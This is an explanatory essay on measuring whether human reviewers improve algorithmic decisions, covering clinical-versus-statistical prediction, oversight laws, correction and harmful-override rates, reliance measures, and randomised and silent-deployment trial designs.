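# Measuring Human Review of Algorithmic Decisions: Experiments and Continuous Quality Checks

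## How people and algorithms share a decision

Human review of algorithmic decisions means that a person looks at what an algorithm proposes, either before or after it takes effect. An "algorithm" here is any fixed procedure that turns data about a case into a score or a proposed decision, from a points table on paper to a neural network. Judges set bail with a risk score in the file, radiologists read mammograms that software has already marked, and managers change prices that a program suggests. Lawmakers and managers usually add a human reviewer in the hope of reducing mistakes. Whether this works has to be tested, which is difficult because a reviewer can introduce errors as well as remove them, and the decision itself often prevents people from seeing the evidence that would show which happened.

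### One case, from data to appeal

Suppose the police arrest a man for theft, and a judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. A clerk enters his age, the charge, his earlier convictions and any missed court dates. An algorithm turns these into a score, say a 20 percent chance that he will fail to appear in court. A rule the court chose in advance turns the score into a recommendation, for instance to release anyone below 30 percent. The judge reads the recommendation with the rest of the file, hears the lawyers and decides. Court staff then carry out the decision. If the judge released him, the outcome, known some weeks later, is whether he comes to court. If the judge detained him, his lawyer can appeal, and a second judge reviews the case.

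A person can enter this chain at several points. The judge in the example takes the algorithm's output as advice and weighs it with other information. A court could instead let the algorithm draft every order and have an official approve each one. It could send an official only the cases that some rule flags, such as scores close to the threshold, and let the rest take effect without review. Or it could let every output take effect at once and have someone check a sample later. Checking later is too late to prevent the errors in the sample, but it does show how common errors are.

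For a time, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to determine fraud without human review. MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged claimants with fraud if they did not answer, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93 percent of these automated findings to be wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. This gap suggests that review helped, but it does not measure the reviewers' contribution, because the cases that reached them may have differed from the others to begin with. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

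### The basic terms

A *recommendation* is the algorithm's output for one case, shown to the person who decides, such as the word "release" on a judge's screen. An *override* is a person's final decision that differs from the recommendation, as when the judge detains the defendant.

Studies compare three ways of deciding. In *human-alone* decisions, the person decides without the recommendation, so the judge rules from the file and the hearing. In *AI-alone* decisions, the algorithm's output is final, so the court releases everyone below 30 percent and nobody else. In *human-with-AI* decisions, the person sees the recommendation and then decides, as in the example.

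A *potential outcome* is what would happen in a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. The man might miss his court date if released, but would be very unlikely to miss it if detained. The court observes only the outcome that follows the decision it makes.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. For example, the judge follows the score even though a paper on the desk shows that the clerk entered someone else's record. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person, as when the judge dismisses the software's estimate of a 20 percent risk but would have believed a probation officer who gave the same figure.

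### What accuracy on test data leaves out

Developers usually test an algorithm on past cases with known outcomes and count how often its output was right. At best, that count measures how well the algorithm performs alone. When a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, the result also depends on which recommendations the person changes.

If an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects 30 of its 100 errors but wrongly overrides 60 of its correct recommendations lowers the number of correct decisions to 870. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation leaves it at 900 and adds only cost. The algorithm's test data can't distinguish these two reviewers from each other or from a third who catches errors and leaves correct recommendations alone.

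People also change how they work once the tool arrives. They may read the file less closely, or spend time checking the output instead of working on the case. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on experiments in which algorithmic output altered how people weighed evidence and how confident and responsible they felt, even though they kept formal authority over the decision. So a measurement of staff accuracy taken before the launch may no longer hold afterwards.

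In a small workshop study on interface design, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check marks that a language model had given to student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating, while some preferred to concentrate on borderline cases. These experts had to invent a method for a task that their training had not covered. The study did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

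### Clinicians, formulas and control rooms

Researchers were comparing people with formulas before the electronic computer existed. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and criminal record, and counted how many were in each man's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists predicted success about as well as the count did. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), they were markedly worse at predicting failure and were undecided about a sizeable share of the men.

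Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether a clinician who combines a fixed set of data in the head predicts better than a rule that combines it mechanically, when there is a short list of possible outcomes. The rule did at least as well in every study, once a later correction had turned one apparent win for the clinicians into a tie. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64 and about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were better in 8. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the data the formula used and more. In a 1943 study, for example, college counsellors had an interview, a personality inventory and extra test scores to help them predict first-year grades. An equation with two variables, an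 aptitude score and the high-school record, did as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from the way Meehl kept score. Group together all people whose recorded data *x* are identical, and let *q* be the share of the group for whom the event occurs. Anyone who predicts from *x* alone must give the whole group the same forecast *p*. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so that lower is better. Its average over the group is

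$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best possible forecast is therefore the group's own rate, and if the future resembles the past, a table of past rates will come close to it. With *q* at 20 percent the best score is 0.16. A judge who moves half the group to 10 percent and half to 30 percent, on hunches unrelated to the outcome, scores 0.17.

A person can beat the table only by knowing something that *x* omits. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but this Friday has a broken leg. The same could happen in the bail court. If 20 of 100 men with identical data will miss their hearing, the judge might know that ten of those 20 will be in hospital that day. Forecasting certain absence for those ten and a one in nine chance for everyone else would lower the score from 0.16 to about 0.09, a large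 gain. Meehl did not deny that clinicians sometimes achieve such gains, but he in effect proposed measuring overrides. Whenever a clinician claims that a case is different, someone should record whether the claim proves right. If the clinician's record is still worse than the table's, the clinic should ignore the claim.

This literature mostly compares humans alone with AI alone. Grove and Meehl dismissed the objection that practitioners "use both" as an evasion, since somebody still has to combine the facts into one prediction about the person being assessed. That is a fair point about prediction, but courts and hospitals now routinely give the formula's output to a person who makes the final decision, and comparisons of formulas with clinicians do not measure how well that arrangement works.

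Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied operators who monitor automated industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks the designers could not automate. Operators must then take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though their skills decay during long stretches of watching. She also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

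Bainbridge's deeper objection concerned competence. If a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no clear basis for judging those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Some of this, the half-hour limit in particular, does not apply to a caseworker who reads files one at a time instead of watching a dial that rarely moves. The objection about competence does apply, most strongly to predictions from data that the person and the formula share, where Meehl's evidence is strongest.

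### Laws that depend on a reviewer

Legislators have made human review a standard safeguard. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation provides for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes every regime it considers as relying on human oversight. Jones, a scholar of technology policy at Georgetown University, had earlier applied Bainbridge's argument to law and warned that policymakers would repeat the engineers' mistake if they treated person and machine as separable.

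The most direct criticism of such laws comes from Ben Green, now at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they share two flaws. First, they assume that people can supervise an algorithm, but the evidence available at the time showed people ignoring good advice and following bad advice. Second, this assumption makes it easier to adopt a faulty or contested algorithm, because the agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard while agency and vendor escape responsibility for the harm. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his later point that overseers have many cases and little time.

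Green accepts that oversight may improve, so his case rests mainly on the burden of proof rather than on a permanent human incapacity. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to give empirical evidence for the form of oversight it proposes. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could proceed. The Michigan figures fit this position better than the claim that reviewers are useless. The error rate was far lower where a person took part, but 44 of every 100 people accused were still accused wrongly, which is too many for the process to be a good safeguard.

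One reply is that human review was never meant only to improve accuracy. Crootof and colleagues, who cite Green's warning without trying to refute it, list several jobs for the person in the loop. Some are corrective, such as fixing factual errors or adapting a general rule to an unusual case. Others have little to do with error rates. A person can give reasons for a prison sentence or a refusal of parole, so that the one affected can accept or contest it. Many legal systems also get part of their legitimacy from letting people tell their own story. Some European lawyers regard a purely automated decision on a serious matter as an affront to dignity because it reduces someone to a data record. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* goes further and argues that what matters is whether the person judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

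*Beyond Explanation* (2026) observes that a lawyer can hold a human official accountable through cross-examination, but cannot cross-examine an algorithm. The paper also notes, however, that a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 lets people test exactly what would have changed the result, which human judgment rarely allows.

The reply is a good argument against abolishing review merely because it fails to raise accuracy, but a much weaker defence of review as agencies often practise it. An official who approves every output unread cannot explain the decisions, and a claimant gains nothing from telling a story to someone who will not act on it. Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who does not understand a recommendation can only rationalise it after the fact. They advise policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, and to be clear about which job the person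 is there to do. A trial that counts wrong decisions can test how well reviewers correct errors, but it does not measure whether anyone received a hearing. An agency that wants its reviewers to provide one has to check for that separately.

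## Choosing the comparison and the measure of error

To find out whether reviewers reduce error, one must first decide what to compare the reviewed decisions with. A hospital could compare doctors who see an algorithm's output with doctors who do not, or with the output applied without review. Doctors who see the output can make fewer errors than one of these alternatives and more than the other, so a study that makes only one comparison is easy to misread.

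### Three questions about the same decisions

A study compares human-with-AI decisions with human-alone decisions to find out whether advice helps the person, and with AI-alone decisions to find out whether the person improves on the algorithm. *Complementarity* means that the combination beats both, so a study needs results from all three conditions to establish it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. The algorithm was right 73 percent of the time on both of these tasks.

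| Question | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Does advice help the person? | Yes: 69% with advice, 55% without | Yes: 90% with advice, 81% without |
| Does the person improve on the algorithm? | No: 69% together, 73% for the algorithm | Yes: 90% together, 73% for the algorithm |
| Is the combination better than both? | No | Yes |

A vendor could truthfully claim that the software raised staff accuracy on the hotel reviews by 14 points, and a finance officer could reply that the software was 4 points more accurate without the staff. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the algorithm. The hotel result is the more typical one, since across 106 experiments people and algorithms together performed better on average than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone.

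A bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found the reverse pattern. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. Cases were randomly assigned so that the judge either saw or did not see a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). The recommendation was based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score computed from age and criminal history. Seeing it did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, but the recommendations applied on their own would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did.

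The right comparison depends on the choice an organisation faces. A court that will never let a score decide alone mainly needs to know whether the score helps its judges. An agency that already automates a decision and is considering hiring reviewers needs the comparison with AI-alone. Many trials of language models cannot help that agency. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about studies that measure how much access to AI changes human performance. Nearly all of these studies compared people who had access with a control group. That design shows whether advice helps the person, but the result can mislead if the control group does not represent the realistic alternative, for example because its members can easily use similar tools on their own.

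The term "complementarity" adds to the confusion. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses it for any case in which the person improves on the algorithm, a weaker standard than outperforming both the person alone and the algorithm alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro advises organisations to run randomised tests of the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, because they tend to overestimate the systems they already have.

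### What overrides add and take away

Managers often watch the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, because the computer records it automatically. But it doesn't measure whether those changes improve accuracy. Suppose two reviewers each check the 1,000 cases from the earlier example, in which the algorithm is right 900 times, and each overrides 80 recommendations, or 8 percent. Reviewer A corrects 30 errors and makes 50 right answers wrong, so accuracy falls from 90 to 88 percent. Reviewer B corrects 60 errors and makes 20 right answers wrong, so accuracy rises to 94 percent.

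The rate at which people depart from a recommendation does not measure how much it influenced them. In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in 24.5 percent of cases, but judges who had not seen it decided differently from what it proposed in 30.1 percent. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points.

Two other rates do measure quality. The *correction rate*, *c*, is the share of the algorithm's wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The *harmful-override rate*, *s*, is the share of the algorithm's correct recommendations that the reviewer changes to a wrong decision. For reviewer A, *c* is 30 out of 100, or 30 percent, and *s* is 50 out of 900, or 5.6 percent. For reviewer B, the rates are 60 percent and 2.2 percent.

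A short derivation shows how the two rates combine in yes-or-no decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues split all cases into right and wrong recommendations, and each of these into those the person followed and those the person overrode. The algorithm's accuracy is the share of cases where the person followed right advice plus the share where the person overrode right advice. Final accuracy is the share where the person followed right advice plus the share where the person overrode wrong advice. Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves only the overrides. If *e* is the algorithm's error rate, then

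$$\text{change in accuracy} = e\,c - (1-e)\,s.$$

Review therefore raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

When *e* is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 9. Reviewer A's ratio of 5.4 is too low, while reviewer B's is 27. To meet the condition, a reviewer must be correct in more than half of all overrides. This is hard with a good algorithm because the reviewer sees nine or more right recommendations for every wrong one.

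The required ratio rises quickly as algorithms improve. It is 3 when the algorithm errs in 25 percent of cases, 9 at 10 percent and 49 at 2 percent. At 2 percent, a reviewer who catches half of all errors must spoil no more than about one right answer in a hundred to break even. With the same two rates, reviewer B would correct 12 of this algorithm's errors and spoil about 22 right answers per 1,000 cases, so B would now lower accuracy by about one percentage point. The possible benefit also shrinks, because even a perfect reviewer could add only 20 right decisions per 1,000.

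In practice, *c* and *s* would change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation, which would lower both rates. The errors that remain in a better algorithm may also be harder to spot. The formula can therefore score reviewers on data from the system they use now, but it does not reliably predict how they will perform with the next one. It applies to whatever cases the reviewer sees, so an agency can also change *e* by sending reviewers only the doubtful ones.

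### A test with used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from a language model. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right in exactly 75 percent of cases. At that error rate, the formula requires *c* to be more than three times *s*.

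Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict corrected 43.8 percent of its errors and wrongly overturned 32.2 percent of its correct answers, a ratio of 1.4. Their final accuracy was 61.8 percent, compared with the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

Another group also saw the model's answers based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone, with an explanation for each. This group's accuracy was higher, at 66.9 percent, even though its members corrected fewer of the model's errors than the first group did (35.4 percent). Their accuracy rose only because they changed fewer right answers to wrong ones (22.6 percent). They followed the model more often whether it was right or wrong, and it was usually right. A study that reported only accuracy would have wrongly suggested that the extra information helped people find mistakes.

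The researchers excluded car dealers and appraisers, so this experiment does not show how professionals would do. It also had no group without advice, so it can show that participants made the algorithm's decisions worse but not whether the advice improved their own decisions.

### When one kind of error costs more

Accuracy treats all errors alike. In most of the decisions that agencies care about, they are not. A *false positive* in the bail trial is cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble if released without it, and a *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from a false negative at 1 and the loss from a false positive at a number ℓ, the *loss ratio*. The expected loss of any way of deciding is then

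$$\text{loss} = \text{share of false negatives} + \ell \times \text{share of false positives}.$$

When ℓ is 1, this is the error rate. Other values can reverse the ranking of two reviewers. Suppose reviewers A and B check patients with symptoms, and missing the disease is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so ℓ is 0.1. If A's 30 corrections all catch missed disease and her 50 harmful overrides all cause unnecessary referrals, she removes 30 units of loss and adds 5, even though she lowers accuracy. If B's 60 corrections all cancel unnecessary referrals and his 20 harmful overrides all miss disease, he removes 6 units and adds 20, even though he raises accuracy.

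People seldom agree on the ratio, so Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison for every ratio from 0.01 to 100 and reported where the data favoured each way of deciding. For missed court dates, judges without the recommendation did better than the recommendation alone if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the data were ambiguous, and they did not favour the recommendation alone at any ratio in the range.

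The threshold of 0.35 means that the judges come out ahead as long as a violent crime is no more than about three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail. Many people would put the ratio much higher, and for them this analysis does not settle whether the judges do better. It also covers only interim data, from roughly 40 percent of the trial's cases, and the researchers describe it as an illustration of their method. Still, readers can see what the evidence implies given their own view of how bad each error is, which a single accuracy figure would not allow. It is best to fix the ratio, or a range, before the results are in, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that favours the preferred system.

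### Time, money and unequal effects

Review also takes time. At six minutes a case, reviewer B spends 100 hours on 1,000 cases and adds 40 correct decisions, or one every two and a half hours. If the algorithm errs in only 2 percent of cases, even a perfect reviewer working at that pace would need five hours for each additional correct decision. Whether review is worth the time depends on how serious a wrong decision is, so a study should record the time per case as well as the errors.

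Giving reviewers more time does not reliably improve their decisions. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which longer deliberation was associated with better resistance to wrong advice but also with more rejection of right advice. Both *c* and *s* rose, so the net effect has to be calculated from the formula. These figures do not show what would happen if a manager doubled the time allowed, because people may simply take longer over harder cases. The paper also found that participants with more at stake tended to defer to wrong advice more often.

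An average can also hide a reviewer who helps one group of people and harms another. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe two field studies with opposite results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse narrowed the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports passed on, from 20 percent under the algorithm alone to 9 percent. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

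Neither result measures error. The gap in how many families staff investigate could narrow because decisions improved for both groups or because they got worse for one. To distinguish these, a study has to calculate *c* and *s* for each group, which takes far more cases than calculating the overall figures. If the algorithm errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and a minority makes up a tenth of the cases, there may be only ten errors for estimating how well reviewers protect that minority. In Dane County, the excess of unnecessary cash bail under the algorithm alone was especially large for non-white arrestees, but several comparisons for white and for female arrestees were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

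### When experts dispute the right answer

All these rates depend on knowing the right answer. In the used-car experiment, three automotive experts set it independently, without seeing the model's advice or the listing site's own price rating. Keeping the advice from them was important because an expert who has seen it may lean towards it. That would make the algorithm look more accurate than it was, and the people who overrode it look less accurate than they were.

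When such experts disagree, researchers usually take the majority view. Some may prefer to drop the disputed cases, but this leaves the easy ones, where a reviewer probably has least to add. It is safer to keep the disputed cases and calculate the result separately with each expert's answers. If review helps by one expert's standard and harms by another's, the study has shown only that the result depends on which expert's answers are used.

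Mistakes in the reference answers matter more as algorithms improve. Suppose an algorithm and a panel of experts each err independently in 2 percent of yes-or-no cases. They will disagree in about 4 percent of cases, and the panel will be wrong in half of these. A reviewer who rightly keeps the algorithm's answer in those cases will be scored as having missed an error. At that level of accuracy, having someone re-examine every case where the panel and algorithm differ, without knowing which gave which answer, is probably a better use of effort than adding more cases.

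Sometimes people disagree about what makes a decision right. Ben-Michael and colleagues call cash bail correct if the person would have misbehaved when released without it. This counts bail as correct even when the person would have misbehaved either way and bail prevented nothing. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on both potential outcomes, with and without cash bail, but accounting for both requires stronger assumptions.

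Some decisions have no right answer. Lee and colleagues studied admissions at a selective American university, where officers build a class that must satisfy competing goals. They trained two models of similar accuracy on slightly different past data. The models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the officer saw one model's score, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's probability of admission.

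This design measures whether an arbitrary feature of the software affects people's lives, and researchers can use it without judging who deserved a place. It cannot show that the officers decided well, because the feature would also have no effect if they ignored the score completely. In that case, the university would have little reason to show them the score.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

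Researchers who study how people use advice have developed their own measures, some of which only describe how much people change their answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the *switch fraction*, which is how often people drop their first answer for the algorithm's, and the *weight of advice*, which is how far they shift towards it on a numerical scale. Someone who estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance. Like the override rate, these figures do not measure whether changing the answer was a good idea.

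*Appropriate reliance* is supposed to fill this gap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a common way to measure it, in which people answer before and after seeing the algorithm's advice. *Relative AI-reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which people switch to the algorithm's answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which people keep their own answer.

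Unlike *c* and *s*, these two measures separate people who needed the advice from people who did not, but they require each person to give an answer before seeing the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. For a study of live work, *c* and *s* are usually more practical.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of reliance leads to contradictions. If people with advice do better than people alone but worse than the algorithm, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the algorithm from how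 well they choose when to follow it.

They define the *reliance level* as the share of cases in which the person takes the algorithm's answer, counting only cases where it differs from the person's own. They then compare actual performance with three reference points:

- The *baseline* is the better of human-alone and AI-alone.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.
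- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the algorithm exactly as often as the real people did.

The *reliance loss* is the benchmark score minus the mis-reliant benchmark score, and it comes from following the algorithm too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is the mis-reliant benchmark score minus people's actual score, and it comes from following the algorithm in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark to express them as shares of what the combination could have gained.

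In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the algorithm is right in 900 and the reviewer alone in 800. They disagree in 200 cases, which are of two recognisable types. In 140 routine cases, the algorithm is right 130 times and the reviewer 10. In 60 unusual cases, the algorithm is right 20 times and the reviewer 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the algorithm in the routine cases and the reviewer in the unusual ones, and gets 920 right. The real reviewer overrides the algorithm only 30 times, correcting 10 errors but changing 20 right answers to wrong ones, and gets 890 right.

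The better instruction to this reviewer would be to override more, but only in unusual cases. The ideal decision-maker overrides 60 times, twice as often as the reviewer. With only 30 overrides, all in unusual cases, the best possible score is 910. So of the 30 right decisions lost against the benchmark, 10 are lost by overriding too seldom and 20 by overriding in the wrong cases. Judged by *c* and *s* alone, the reviewer does harm, and a manager who saw only those two numbers might reasonably order fewer overrides.

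Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In one on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the algorithm was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding complementarity. In another, on law-school admission questions, people with advice beat both people alone and the algorithm. The original researchers suspected that explanations had brought no further gain because they made people rely on the algorithm too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, so telling participants to be more sceptical in general would hardly have helped.

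The method needs more data than the simple rates do, including the person's own answer for each case and an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have known. The estimate is the weak point because, when every case is unique, a computer that searches the recorded data for the best choice can in effect use hindsight, which makes bad luck look like poor discrimination. Guo and colleagues treat this estimate as an upper limit. They obtain a lower one by grouping similar cases and checking the result on held-back data, and they report that their conclusions held under both.

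## Choosing what to randomise and for how long

Once an organisation has chosen a comparison and a measure, it has to decide which cases or people get the tool. If staff choose for themselves, the keen ones will use it, and any gain in accuracy may come from them rather than the algorithm. Random assignment prevents this because, on average, it makes the groups alike in everything except the tool. An organisation can randomise single cases, the people who decide them or whole workplaces, and it can keep the groups fixed or swap them partway through. The choice affects the result as well as the cost, because seeing the tool's advice on Monday's cases may change how someone decides Tuesday's cases without it.

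### Running the algorithm unseen

*Silent deployment* means running the algorithm on live cases and recording its output without showing it to the people making the decisions. Hospitals also call this a silent trial or shadow mode. It needs no randomisation because it doesn't affect any decisions, and it gives human-alone and AI-alone results on the same cases.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-back test data its AUC was 0.90. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery above one that does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and at the chosen threshold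 the model flagged every kidney. The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data, but adjusting for age and for the affected side hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 on a second group of patients.

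If doctors had seen the first version, a trial would have measured how well they cope with a broken tool. Silent deployment avoids this and takes few resources, but it can't measure the correction rate or the harmful-override rate because nobody reviews the tool's output. Many silent trials also don't measure everything they could. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the output against the clinical truth on site.

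Silent recording remains useful once a trial begins. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that software can also store the hidden recommendation for control cases. Researchers then know how often people make the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

Silent deployment is also the only arrangement that keeps the people who decide unaware of the assignment. The protocol *Implementing an evidence-based computerized decision support system linked to electronic health records* notes that a doctor who sees a reminder on the screen knows that the patient is in the intervention group. Doctors in the control group may try harder because they know they are being compared, or they may lose interest. Researchers can still keep everyone else unaware, and they should do so for whoever establishes the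 right answers. In the hospital trial *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations*, neither the project team nor the statisticians knew which patients were in which group.

### Cases, people or whole sites

Randomising cases takes the fewest resources. Each person decides some cases with advice and some without, so differences in skill or strictness between people largely cancel out. This design is also easy to run, since a hospital can store the assignment in each patient's record.

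The weakness of randomising individual cases is that the same person works in both groups. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, a study of antipsychotic prescriptions for older patients, gives this as its reason for randomising doctors instead. A doctor who learns from an alert that the drug is a poor choice may then avoid it for a control patient too. This is called *contamination*, and it can make a useful tool look ineffective because the control group also improves. In *Patient-specific computer-based decision support in primary healthcare*, 15 doctors at one health centre treated patients from both groups, and the researchers concluded that such learning had probably reduced the measured effect.

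Contamination can also exaggerate the tool's benefit. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice* describes a trial among family doctors whose planners rejected randomisation by patient, partly for safety. A doctor who had seen an alert for one patient might assume that the next patient, with no alert, had no problem. Control patients would then get worse care than if the tool did not exist, and the difference would be counted as a benefit of the tool.

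Randomising people removes both problems, since each person sees advice on every case or on none. It needs more people, and a small trial may by chance put most of the strict reviewers in one group. The antipsychotic study reduced this risk by sorting doctors into bands by how often they had prescribed the drugs the year before, then randomising within each band. Colleagues can still influence one another by talking and by covering each other's absences. A control doctor may, for example, inherit a patient whom a colleague has already treated with the tool's help.

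Randomising whole sites deals with most of that. It is also the better choice when people compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds in Wang and Baiocchi's example. If the algorithm prompts doctors to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for the control doctors' patients, and the trial compares two groups that the tool has affected in opposite ways. But organisations seldom have many sites, and sites differ in many ways besides the tool.

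*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants affect one another, checking during the trial who actually uses the tool, and keeping the model version fixed. Paskov and colleagues interviewed experts who described models that changed mid-study, which leaves researchers unsure what they tested.

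### How much one case affects the next

Laboratory evidence suggests that algorithmic advice can keep influencing people's decisions after it is no longer shown. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments in which people sorted cases in a simulated medical task, some with help from a biased algorithm. When the helped participants later worked alone, they repeated the algorithm's errors. A follow-up paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, describes a group of clinicians whose own decisions shifted after they had repeatedly seen a model's predictions, apparently because they had unintentionally picked up the model's criteria. After this kind of exposure, people's unassisted decisions are no longer the human-alone decisions a trial needs.

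Researchers have not always found such spillover in hospital trials. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* randomised patients with acute kidney injury, so the same doctors could treat both groups. The alerts' effectiveness did not change significantly with how long a hospital had used them (p = 0.51) or how many a doctor had already seen (p = 0.48). This is mildly reassuring, but detecting a change in an effect takes far more data than detecting the effect itself.

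Ordinary contamination may be tolerable. According to *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers mental-health trials, about one in eight control participants typically received the treatment under test. If those participants got its full benefit, a true gain of 4 points would look like 3.5, and a trial would need about 31 percent more cases to detect it. Randomising whole sites often requires a much larger increase. Some trials in the review assigned treatment both by group and by individual, and comparisons within those trials gave little evidence that the two methods produced effects of different sizes. These findings may not apply to software, however, because a doctor who learns a rule from an alert can apply it to every control patient rather than to one in eight.

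In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) note that people may respond to the share of their cases that come with advice. This can bias a trial even if control decisions stay exactly as they were. Someone who sees a score on half the files may ignore it for the sake of consistency, but use it if every file had one. A trial that randomises cases would then underestimate the effect of providing scores for every case.

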